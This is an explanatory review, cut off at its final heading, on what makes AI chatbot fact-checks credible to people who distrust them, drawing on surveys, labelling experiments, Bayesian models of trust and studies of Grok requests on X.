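# What makes an AI system's factual judgments credible to people who distrust it

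## What it means to find an AI's factual judgment credible

Fact-checking means judging whether a specific public claim is true and publishing the judgment, usually with reasons. Journalists and specialist organisations did this work for most of its history, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes social media companies moving away from human fact-checkers and building chatbots into their platforms instead. On X, a user can mention the chatbot Grok under a post and get a verdict in reply. Many people who get these verdicts distrust AI, the company behind it, or the sources it uses. Researchers have begun to study, mostly in the United States, when these people believe an AI anyway.

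Suppose a voter who dislikes her state's governor sees the headline "Governor Spent Flood-Relief Money on Own House" on her phone. She is pleased and not very surprised. She asks the app's chatbot about it. The chatbot answers that the headline is false and that the money went to a county road, and it links to the state's accounts and a newspaper report as confirmation. But she thinks chatbots make things up, suspects the company that runs this one of favouring the governor's party, and stopped trusting the newspaper years ago.

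Whether the verdict is accurate depends only on what happened to the money. Its credibility depends on how far the voter takes the chatbot's word as a reason to believe it, so she can doubt an accurate verdict or believe a wrong one. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots changed people's trust in headlines even when the chatbots had the facts wrong.

Her stated trust in AI does not show how far a verdict would move her. Suppose she put the chance that the headline was true at eight in ten before asking the chatbot, and at five in ten afterwards. An hour later, she tells a pollster that she does not trust AI at all to check facts. These responses are consistent, because the pollster asked about AI in general, while her change of mind concerned one claim that came with a link to public accounts, and even a source she thinks poorly of can make her less sure. The drop also does not prove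 that she found the chatbot credible, since the accounts may have persuaded her, or the verdict may only have prompted her to look at the headline again.

### What people distrust when they distrust an AI's verdict

The voter distrusts AI in general, the company that owns this system, and the newspaper it drew on. Surveys often don't separate these. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC asked 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026 what would make them likely to consider a piece of information factual. Only 9% said they would be extremely or very likely to do so if an AI bot or agent had verified it, compared with 17% for verification by the media and 49% for verification by scientists. But the question named no company and no sources, so some of the people who rejected "an AI bot" may have been thinking of an owner they dislike. The question also doesn't show how they would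 judge an AI that passes on what scientists have found, though AI often relies on such experts.

People have reason to distrust a chatbot's owner, because the company can change the chatbot's political slant through the instructions it gives the model and the sources it lets the model search. He and colleagues cite Grok, which its makers set up to be "not woke", as the best-known case. In their own experiment, they built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, only by telling it which outlook to reflect and restricting its searches to outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning version and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. A user who has no objection to AI itself could reasonably object to either version.

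Trust in the experts and media behind a verdict divides along party lines and can change quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year* reports that in September 2026, 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, had at least some trust in information from national news organisations. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies say about the government rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A chatbot that cited federal agencies throughout that period would have ended it relying on sources that more Republicans and fewer Democrats trusted.

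A person can have one of these kinds of distrust without the other. He et al. cite an experiment by Horne (2025) in which warnings attributed to AI worked better than warnings from other sources on people with low trust in news organisations. Some people may see a machine as a way to avoid relying on journalists. This is a version of what researchers call the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. Evidence that the chatbot is usually right would address the voter's worry about AI, but not her worry about the newspaper.

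### How researchers measure a change of belief

In this literature, a fact-check is a published judgment on whether a specific claim is true. A label is a short mark attached to a post or headline, such as "false information", often with no reasons given. Correction is a broader term for any message meant to replace a false belief with a true one, which can include a long conversation with a chatbot. Researchers call a claim congruent when it favours the reader's political side and incongruent when it hurts that side. They apply the same terms to sources, depending on which side the reader thinks the source is on. In the voter's case, the headline is congruent and she sees the chatbot as incongruent.

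A message that makes people doubt everything would lower belief in false headlines without helping people tell them from true ones. Researchers therefore also measure discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. If people on average rate true headlines at 60 out of 100 and false ones at 45, discernment is 15. If a warning lowers both ratings by ten points, discernment is still 15.

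Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments with random assignment. People who look up fact-checks in daily life differ from people who do not in interest, education and many other ways, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the effect of fact-checks. In an experiment, a computer randomly chooses who sees a fact-check. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in every other respect, so apart from chance, any difference in their answers is due to the message.

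For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 American Republicans a simulated social media feed in September 2025. It had 17 posts, 12 of them containing misleading political statements. A quarter of the misleading posts, chosen at random, carried no label, and the rest carried one attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI. Participants who reacted to at least one post liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts. Labels of any kind cut that by 1.8 percentage points, or about 3%. Labels also improved a behavioural measure of discernment, widening the gap between engagement with true posts and engagement with misleading ones from 1.5 points to 4.4. These effects are small, and what people did with posts is only indirect evidence of what they believed.

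When studies use different rating scales, researchers often report Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means the average person who saw the message scored higher than about 79% of those who did not. With a *d* of 0.05, the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

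Hegemann also preregistered her study by filing her hypotheses and planned analysis in a public archive before collecting data. This stops a researcher from running many analyses and presenting the one that worked as the plan. It also makes failed predictions visible. Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would reduce engagement less than labels from fact-checkers, but they reduced it slightly more. Her sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and was younger and more female than Republicans at large. Experiments of this kind also can't show how many people would come across a fact-check, or read it, without being paid.

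### What human fact-checkers had already established

People who expect the voter to resist correction can cite an influential 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. It reported that correcting the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction made some conservatives believe it more strongly. This became famous as the backfire effect, and people still use it to argue for giving up on fact-checking.

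Later studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, cite a 2020 review that concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. Measuring a belief with a single question is often unreliable, and earlier work had traced some backfire findings to this problem. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* therefore used several questions per belief, and it failed to reproduce a backfire effect for vaccines.

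Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) tested for a backfire effect in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*. They showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Olympics, some on charged subjects such as transgender athletes, and questioned them again after the Games. They had preregistered their design and thought a small backfire effect possible, but found none (*d* = 0.048). Fact-checks that confirmed true statements raised belief in them substantially (*d* = 0.71 to 0.91). People who had seen a false claim debunked were slightly more inclined to think that others believed it (*d* = 0.125). Wack and colleagues also mention a possible exception that matters for a chatbot whose readers place it on the other political side. In earlier work, fact-checks issued by members of the opposing political camp were more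 likely to backfire.

Corrections usually move supporters of both parties towards the truth, though not always equally far. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which fact-checks of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claims reduced belief in the false claims among both his supporters and Hillary Clinton's, though less among his. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, found that fact-checks also reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In *Would I lie to you?*, British participants sharply reduced their belief in false statements even when a politician from their own side had made them.

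Corrections have narrower effects than this may suggest. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments run during the 2020 US election, in which gains in accuracy faded with time and effects on political attitudes were minuscule. The voter may accept that the governor never touched the flood money and still dislike her as much as before. Correcting single claims may not change a general belief either. When Carey et al. (2024) debunked false claims about fraud in Arizona's 2022 election for governor, participants dropped those claims but kept their views on how common fraud is. Broader beliefs can change, however. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment on 871 Republicans just before the 2024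 election. The treatment raised belief in the integrity of US elections in general by a *d* of between 0.6 and 0.8, and the change lasted at least two weeks. The results probably differ because this material addressed the general question, while Carey's fact-checks dealt with one state.

### Distrust of fact-checkers and what it predicts

Many people have long distrusted human fact-checkers too, but a person can think fact-checkers are biased and still want platforms to use them. In a Pew survey from early 2019, Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers ...*, found that 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side, against 29% of Democrats. More recent polls on related questions look milder. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reported that, in January 2025, 55% of Republicans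 and 73% of Democrats found it acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checkers for unverified health posts. In the same month, 63% of Republicans told the MIT researchers David Rand and Cameron Martel that they supported "false information" labels based on fact-checkers' verdicts, according to the researchers' opinion piece in The Hill, *We need content moderation*.

Martel and Rand had already tested whether such distrust makes labels useless. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises the study. They first gave 1,000 people an eight-question scale of trust in fact-checkers. Republicans scored lower, and those who knew more about the news or did better on tests of analytic thinking scored lower still, so ignorance does not explain the distrust. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) adds that Republican-leaning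 participants had less trust in fact-checking organisations, whether those organisations leaned left or right.

Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, recruited through several online survey services. Everyone saw a politically balanced mix of true and false headlines. Some participants, chosen at random, saw warning labels on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no labels. In ten experiments, participants judged how accurate each headline was, and in the other eleven, they said whether they would share it.

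| Reduction relative to the unlabelled group | All participants | Low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in labelled false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share them | 24.6% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 40 people in 100 would have believed a headline without a label, a cut of 27.6% leaves 29 believers and a cut of 12.9% leaves 35. Distrust therefore removed more than half of the labels' effect on belief. But the labels still reduced belief even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least, and there was no sign of backfire.

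The trust scale did predict whether people would choose to see warning labels when they had the option. Distrust may therefore do more to keep people from seeing fact-checks than to stop the ones they see from changing their minds. Research on election fraud claims suggests the same. Reifler, who co-wrote the original backfire paper, later found with other colleagues that Trump supporters changed their views on fraud claims when randomly assigned to see fact-checks, and that a key reason the myth of a stolen 2020 election persisted was that most people came across little material on the subject. This matters for chatbots because many of them check a claim only when somebody asks.

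Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people who distrust fact-checkers still follow their labels, but the experiments cannot show which is right. People may accept that one headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general. They may worry about their reputation, though that explains reluctance to share a headline better than it explains private ratings of its accuracy. Some Republicans may be repeating what their party's leaders say about fact-checkers without holding the view very deeply. A label may also prompt people to examine the headline and spot its flaws for themselves, in which case the fact-checker's credibility hardly matters.

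The remaining suggestion is that people trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. A fact-checker who is always right can still look partisan if most of the claims she picks come from one party. That complaint applies much less to a chatbot, since the voter chose the headline herself. It still applies to automated accounts that pick which posts to correct, as some now do for Community Notes, X's system of user-rated notes.

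## Theory: when a distrustful reader has reason to believe a verdict

In Martel and Rand's experiments, people gave some weight to labels from fact-checkers they distrusted. This need not be a mistake, because a reader can still have reason to change her mind when she only partly trusts a source. The strength of that reason depends on what she suspects about the source, and she can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

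### The voter's arithmetic

The voter gave the headline about the governor's house an 80% chance of being true. Suppose first that she thinks the chatbot is honest and correctly judges 90% of true headlines and 90% of false ones. Out of 100 headlines like this one, she expects 80 to be true and the chatbot to call 8 of those false by mistake. She also expects it to call 18 of the 20 false ones false. So 18 of its 26 "false" verdicts would be correct, and after hearing "false" she should think there is a 69% chance that the headline is false.

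The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Her starting odds that the headline is false are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing "false" if the headline is false, divided by the chance of hearing it if the headline is true. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%, as before.

But she suspects that the company has slanted the chatbot to answer "false" to every headline that damages the governor's party. Say she puts the chance of this at 50%. If the headline is false, the chance of hearing "false" is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If the headline is true, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The ratio of the two chances drops from 9 to about 1.7, and her belief that the headline is false rises only to 30%.

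The verdict also makes her more suspicious of the chatbot. An honest chatbot had a 26% chance of calling this headline false, while a slanted one was certain to, so her suspicion that it is slanted rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26), or 79%. If the chatbot then rejects another damaging headline that she thinks 80% likely to be true, her belief that the second headline is false rises only from 20% to 23%, and her suspicion reaches 94%, even though the chatbot may have been right both times. A much weaker suspicion of slant, one in seven, is enough to leave the voter at five in ten, as in the earlier example.

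She might instead give a 50% chance that the company has slanted the chatbot towards her own side, so that it calls every headline damaging to the governor true. A chatbot slanted that way would never have answered "false", so she can rule out that slant. She then has as much reason to believe the verdict as if she had never suspected the company.

| Who calls the headline false | Chance of this if it is false | Chance of this if it is true | Ratio | Her belief that it is false |
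|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest checker | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 69% |
| One perhaps slanted against her side | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 30% |
| One perhaps slanted towards her side | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 69% |
| Both suspected checkers, with independent errors | 0.43 | 0.03 | 15.5 | 80% |
| Both suspected checkers, with identical errors | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 69% |

The last two rows cover cases where two checkers with opposite suspected slants agree. If they err independently, she multiplies their ratios and reaches about 80%. If both rely on the same newspaper report, they give the same answer whenever both are honest. Once the checker she suspects of favouring her side has answered "false", the other is certain to do the same, either because it is slanted or because it read the same report. Its agreement therefore adds no evidence, and she stays at 69%.

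The checker she suspects of favouring her does most of the persuading. Two independent checkers of that kind would take her to 95%, while two of the other kind would take her only to 43%. But a mixed pair also persuades her political opponents. When a headline damages her own party, the checkers swap roles, and her opponents hear a surprising verdict from the one they expected to take their side.

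### How a novice can choose between experts

The example takes the voter's suspicions as given, but she also needs some way of forming them. She is unlikely to succeed by working out the answer herself, because training gives experts an advantage, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks instead how a novice could judge two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use.

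She can start with their arguments. Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only an expert can assess, from exoteric ones, which the novice can assess too. The voter can look up whether the state's accounts list a payment for a county road, but she may need an accountant to tell her whether it came from the flood-relief fund. Even when she cannot follow the argument, she may notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick and smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing more. The warning applies even more to chatbots, which can be fluent whether they are right or wrong.

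She can also count how many other experts agree, but Goldman shows that numbers alone can be worthless. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The same goes for a follower who copies him only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as she is just as likely to copy him when he is wrong as when he is right. In Goldman's notation, *X* and *Y* are two experts and *H* is a hypothesis that both believe. *Y*'s agreement counts as extra evidence only if

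P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

*Y* can still meet this condition after hearing *X*'s reasons if she looks for flaws that *X* missed and agrees only after finding none. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* summarises a criticism of Goldman by David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, who argue that *Y* does not always have to check the matter herself. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data, but their agreement still carries weight because they have good reasons for trusting the specialists they do.

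Goldman treats credentials and ratings, which come from other experts, as another form of agreement. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be an outside auditor's score. If the auditor took its answer key from the newspaper that the voter distrusts, a high score would do little to reassure her.

A novice can often find evidence of interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder for an outsider to spot, and it also makes agreement within the field weaker evidence.

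Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best guide. The novice can check some of the expert's past answers without expert knowledge, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may later be one that anyone can answer. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can conclude that they have knowledge she lacks.

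Track records are often unavailable. Goldman notes that jurors cannot research the witnesses in front of them. The voter also suspects the chatbot only on headlines that hurt one party, so a perfect record on eclipses would show that it is competent but would not address her suspicion. In the example, a single verdict of "true" on another headline damaging the governor would refute that suspicion, because a chatbot slanted in the way she fears would never give one.

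### What can stand in for trust

A speaker's situation can give a listener reason to believe him even if his character does not. In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modelled a speaker who tells a listener which of two options is better for her and is free to lie. Lupia (2004) explains in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* that, without other information, she has reason to follow him only if she sees some chance that he knows the answer and a better-than-even chance that their interests agree. If she is wrong about him, he can mislead her.

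Verification, penalties for lying and costly effort can each make up for weak trust. Lupia and McCubbins represent verification as a chance that the truth replaces the speaker's message before the listener hears it. If the voter's chatbot has a 50% chance of such a replacement, her belief that the headline is false rises to 47% instead of 30%, even though she trusts the company no more than before. A penalty works if she believes the company would lose more than it gained by giving a false verdict. Costly effort is a weaker substitute. A speaker who works to be heard shows that he cares about the outcome, but not that he is honest, and a chatbot can produce a long, careful-looking answer with almost no effort.

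Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory. One person advised another to predict "heads" or "tails" on a coin toss, and the second person earned a dollar for each correct prediction. Hidden die rolls determined what the adviser knew and whether he gained from correct or incorrect predictions. Some rounds added verification, penalties or a charge for speaking. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without detailed knowledge in a range of such settings.

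In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins had experts compete in front of experimental jurors. The competition produced enough honesty to improve the jurors' decisions, although game theory predicted it would not help. Penalties or the threat of verification improved the decisions further. Chatbot users usually know much less than these participants about who checks the system and what happens when it is wrong, so similar safeguards may add less to its credibility.

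Economists also distinguish evidence a listener can check from mere assertion. In 1981, Paul Milgrom analysed a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them. A sceptical buyer assumes that anything he leaves out is bad, so he does best to disclose everything. This works even if she doesn't trust him, as long as she knows that he has the facts, knows which way he wants to push her, and can check what he shows her. By the same reasoning, if the chatbot calls the headline false without linking to accounts it could easily have found, the voter can take the missing link as a sign that the accounts do not support its verdict.

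The argument weakens when the speaker can fake the evidence. In the model in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender changes his strategy as it becomes easier for the public to check his claims. He may give more precise information, but past a certain point he starts falsifying evidence, for example by fabricating engagement or padding counts. When checking becomes easy enough, he switches to repression. A link reassures the voter only as far as she believes that nobody has tampered with the linked document.

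### Skill, honesty and wishful thinking

Psychologists have long divided a source's credibility into expertise, meaning whether it knows the truth, and trustworthiness, meaning whether it would tell her the truth. These correspond to the two beliefs in Lupia and McCubbins's model, and distrust of either can look similar to an observer. If the voter thought the chatbot honest but only 60% accurate, its verdict would raise her belief that the headline was false to 27%, close to the 30% she reached when she suspected a slant. But doubts about its skill weaken all its verdicts, while a suspected slant weakens only those that help the party she thinks it favours.

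Lupia and McCubbins also studied both beliefs in a survey experiment with 1,464 people. Some heard that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed prison spending. A fifth heard about no host. Participants gave their own view on prisons and said how much the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him on politics. Lupia concludes that perceived knowledge and trust matter most, and that ideology matters because people infer those two things from it. If so, people could believe a source on the other side when they think it knows the subject and has no reason to mislead them. The experiment assigned the hosts at random but not people's opinions of them, so it is weaker evidence on this point than its design might suggest.

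People who rely on what the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic expect a machine to calculate accurately and without partisan bias, so the heuristic affects both beliefs. It gives the voter much less reason for confidence once she thinks about who configured the machine.

All this assumes that the voter wants to know what happened to the money. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to be true, for instance by looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. In the example, following Bayes' rule was enough to make the voter reject a verdict that hurt her side and raise her suspicion of the chatbot from 50% to 79%. People often diagnose motivated reasoning when they see this reaction.

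A better test keeps the unwelcome verdict but changes who gives it. A verdict of "false" from a checker she expected to favour her side should persuade her if she is weighing the source, but she should still resist it if she is protecting a belief she likes. People may do some of both, and the starting figure of 80% may itself partly reflect wishful thinking.

### How distrust keeps itself going

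A small amount of wishful thinking can produce a large difference in trust. In the model of Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, people never find out the truth about the issues in the news. They judge a source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Accuracy in this model is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with one party's position. Over many issues, and as long as the biases are not too large, a person's trust in a source settles at

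trust = source's accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) / her own accuracy.

Suppose the voter's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 towards her party. She will trust a neutral outlet with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.6. For an outlet on her side with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6, her trust is 0.4 + (0.1 × 0.6)/0.2 = 0.7, so she prefers the less accurate source. A supporter of the other party with the opposite bias trusts that outlet at 0.1. The effect is large because the formula divides by her own accuracy. She knows her reasoning is weak, so she expects even an excellent source to agree with it only slightly, and she takes a little extra agreement as a sign of high accuracy.

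In the model, a neutral source can also look hostile to both sides. When the voter knows each party's position, her biased reasoning leads her to believe that her party is right more often than it is, so an outlet that favours neither party seems biased against hers. With the figures above, she and an opposing voter would each see the neutral outlet as biased by about 0.35 towards the other's side.

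People on opposing sides of an issue often see the same news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre, and each group thought it was biased against them. Even a perfectly neutral AI fact-checker would probably draw complaints from both sides, so those complaints would not show that it was biased.

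Reading a wider range of sources may not help, because Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be just as large among people who see every source. Their results come from a mathematical model, not data on real readers, and depend on nobody ever learning the truth. When the truth does come out, as with Goldman's eclipse, people can judge sources by the facts instead of by their own opinions.

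### When distrust comes with instructions

In the model, people come to distrust a source on their own, but others can also teach them to distrust it. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which writers often treat as the same thing. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear other views because their friends and news sources omit those views. In an echo chamber, people may hear other views all the time, but fellow members have taught them that outsiders are dishonest or unreliable. Hearing the missing information can burst a bubble but strengthen an echo chamber.

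Objections can strengthen people's trust in leaders who predicted them. If a voter's favourite commentator has warned her that a chatbot will deny a story, the denial confirms the warning, and she may trust the commentator more. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer stormed the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Other believers on an online forum decided that he was a paid actor, which they took as further proof of the plot.

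Conspiracy theories also lead believers to misapply Goldman's point about the guru and followers. A believer treats outsiders who reached the same conclusion separately as if they all spoke for a single source, so she gives their agreement too little weight. If the voter thought that one group secretly controlled both of the checkers she suspects, she would no longer count their agreement as two separate verdicts.

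Nguyen calls members of echo chambers "surprisingly close to rational", given what others have led them to believe. Someone can be right to distrust most of the people around them, as an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been. Endre Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues similarly that echo chambers can form even when the individuals in them are rational, although they are often bad for the group.

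Begby also argues that a warning can make it rational to discount evidence before it arrives. *Evidential Preemption* (2021) describes speakers who make a claim and add that others will deny it. If the listener has good reason to accept the claim, Begby argues, she also has reason to trust the speaker's view of all the evidence, including the denial he predicts. She therefore expects the denial, and it should barely change her mind when it comes.

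Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning adds almost nothing. Suppose a stranger tells you that it is 2 p.m. but that other people may say 4 p.m. You should trust him less than if he had just told you the time, because he has revealed a disagreement. A law professor who warns you about television pundits may be worth believing, but only because you already had reason to think she knew more than they did. On this view, a rational listener takes account of the coming denial as soon as she hears about it, so the warning mostly changes when she lowers her confidence rather than by how much.

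Butzer makes a strong case against warnings that only predict disagreement, but sets aside warnings that attack the other source's honesty. If the commentator gives the voter real evidence that the company slants its chatbot, she has learned something new and, by Bayes' rule, should give the verdict less weight. If she accepts the accusation only because she already trusts him, her reason for doubting the verdict is no better than her reason for trusting him.

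### What each change to an AI's verdict should do

These theories make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one feature of a verdict and keeps the rest the same.

The effect of labeling a verdict as AI-generated should depend on the reader. The label should make the verdict more credible to readers who think journalists are slanted and machines merely make mistakes, and less credible to readers who trust journalists and think chatbots invent things. An average effect near zero could therefore result from two large, opposite effects. If the label works through the machine heuristic (the assumption that machines are more objective than people), naming the system's owner should weaken its effect.

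Changing the AI's apparent political side should matter more. In the example, a verdict of "false" moves the voter to 30% if she suspects the system of favouring the governor's party, and to 69% if she suspects it of favouring her own. Motivated reasoning predicts a smaller difference, because the verdict is equally unwelcome in both cases. A reader who weighs her sources should find an AI with a known leaning most convincing when it rules against its own side.

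When a reader can check an AI system's explanation, her trust in the system should matter less to whether she believes its verdict, because she can judge the reasons without relying on the system. If explanations she cannot check persuade her just as well, she is probably responding to fluency or apparent expertise, and a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict should persuade her too.

A distrustful reader should give a cited source as much weight as she trusts it, minus some allowance for the chance that the AI has misreported it. A newspaper she doesn't trust will add little, and five other articles that copy it will add nothing more. If she is in an echo chamber that has taught her to expect a mainstream institution to lie, a link to that institution may even strengthen her original belief.

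Endorsements should help a distrustful reader most when they come from people she expected to reject the verdict. Community Notes applies a related idea with its bridging algorithm, which favors notes rated helpful by users who usually disagree. The endorsers also need to be somewhat independent of one another. Three chatbots that repeat the same mistaken news report give her no more reason to believe it than one does.

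## Surveys, usage records and audits: who distrusts which AI, and whether the systems lean

How much any of these changes could help depends on which systems people already distrust and what they suspect them of. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats are about equally wary of AI in general. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) gives the results of a June 2025 Pew survey, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable with the idea of using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. With samples of this size, the gap between Republicans and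 Democrats could easily be chance.

Few people of any party trust AI fully. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 2% of American adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, 29% trusted it somewhat and 60% distrusted it. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 69% of Americans trust AI companies little or not at all. Even perfect factual accuracy would not remove all of this distrust, since most people told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI is developing too fast and that it endangers their private data.

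People are using AI more all the same. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, though 65% never did. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports from the same survey that 77% come across these summaries at least sometimes. People who distrust chatbots can choose not to open one, but would find search summaries harder to avoid.

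*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in mid-October, 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots to follow the midterm elections. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 71% of this group, or about 6% of all adults, used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

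### What people tell pollsters

Small differences in a question can change these figures a good deal. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll by the firm Change Research in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, almost twice Pew's figure. But Pew surveyed all adults and asked what they were doing rather than what they planned to do. Change Research also recruited people through online adverts and text messages, which probably reached heavier internet users.

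Survey answers about accuracy are harder to interpret. Haner reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Some of them will have caught real mistakes, and others will have rejected accurate news they disliked. People who believed every mistake wouldn't report any. The figure therefore can't show how often chatbots are wrong or how often users believe them.

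In the Gallup survey, 46% of people who used AI trusted it at least somewhat, well above the figure for adults as a whole. Using AI may have reassured them, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to try it. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Self-reported trust is still a fairly good guide to who is likely to seek out an AI's verdict, much as distrust of fact-checkers predicted who would decline to see warning labels.

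### What people do on X

Public posts on X add a record of behaviour to the polls. Users there can question Grok or a rival bot run by the search company Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from February to September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports from the same research that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site.

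People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Renault and colleagues take this as a sign that attitudes to particular models are polarising. They also found in a survey experiment that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when Grok was named as the fact-checker. Together with the Pew and Verasight polls, these results suggest that partisans disagree more about which AI to trust than about whether to trust AI at all.

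People can tag a bot without trusting it, though. Some do it to mock the person who wrote the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used an AI model to sort 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Others may tag Grok because it belongs to the site they are on.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from the first three months after its launch on X. Requests to verify a claim made up 17.8% of them, and general requests for information made up 36.6%. In the data, 76.8% of users appeared only once. This probably overstates the share who asked only once, because the study used a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked five times might appear in it once. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers, so in most cases few people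 besides the person asking could have been persuaded.

When other users did respond, they were politer to Grok than to humans. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections of false claims on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud, half from people writing in their own words and half from people who had brought in Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, and none of the Grok ones had. People may accept correction more easily from a machine, but the Grok group also included people who had only asked it whether a claim was true, which is milder than telling a stranger he is wrong. The lack of personal attacks also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

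### How often the bots agree

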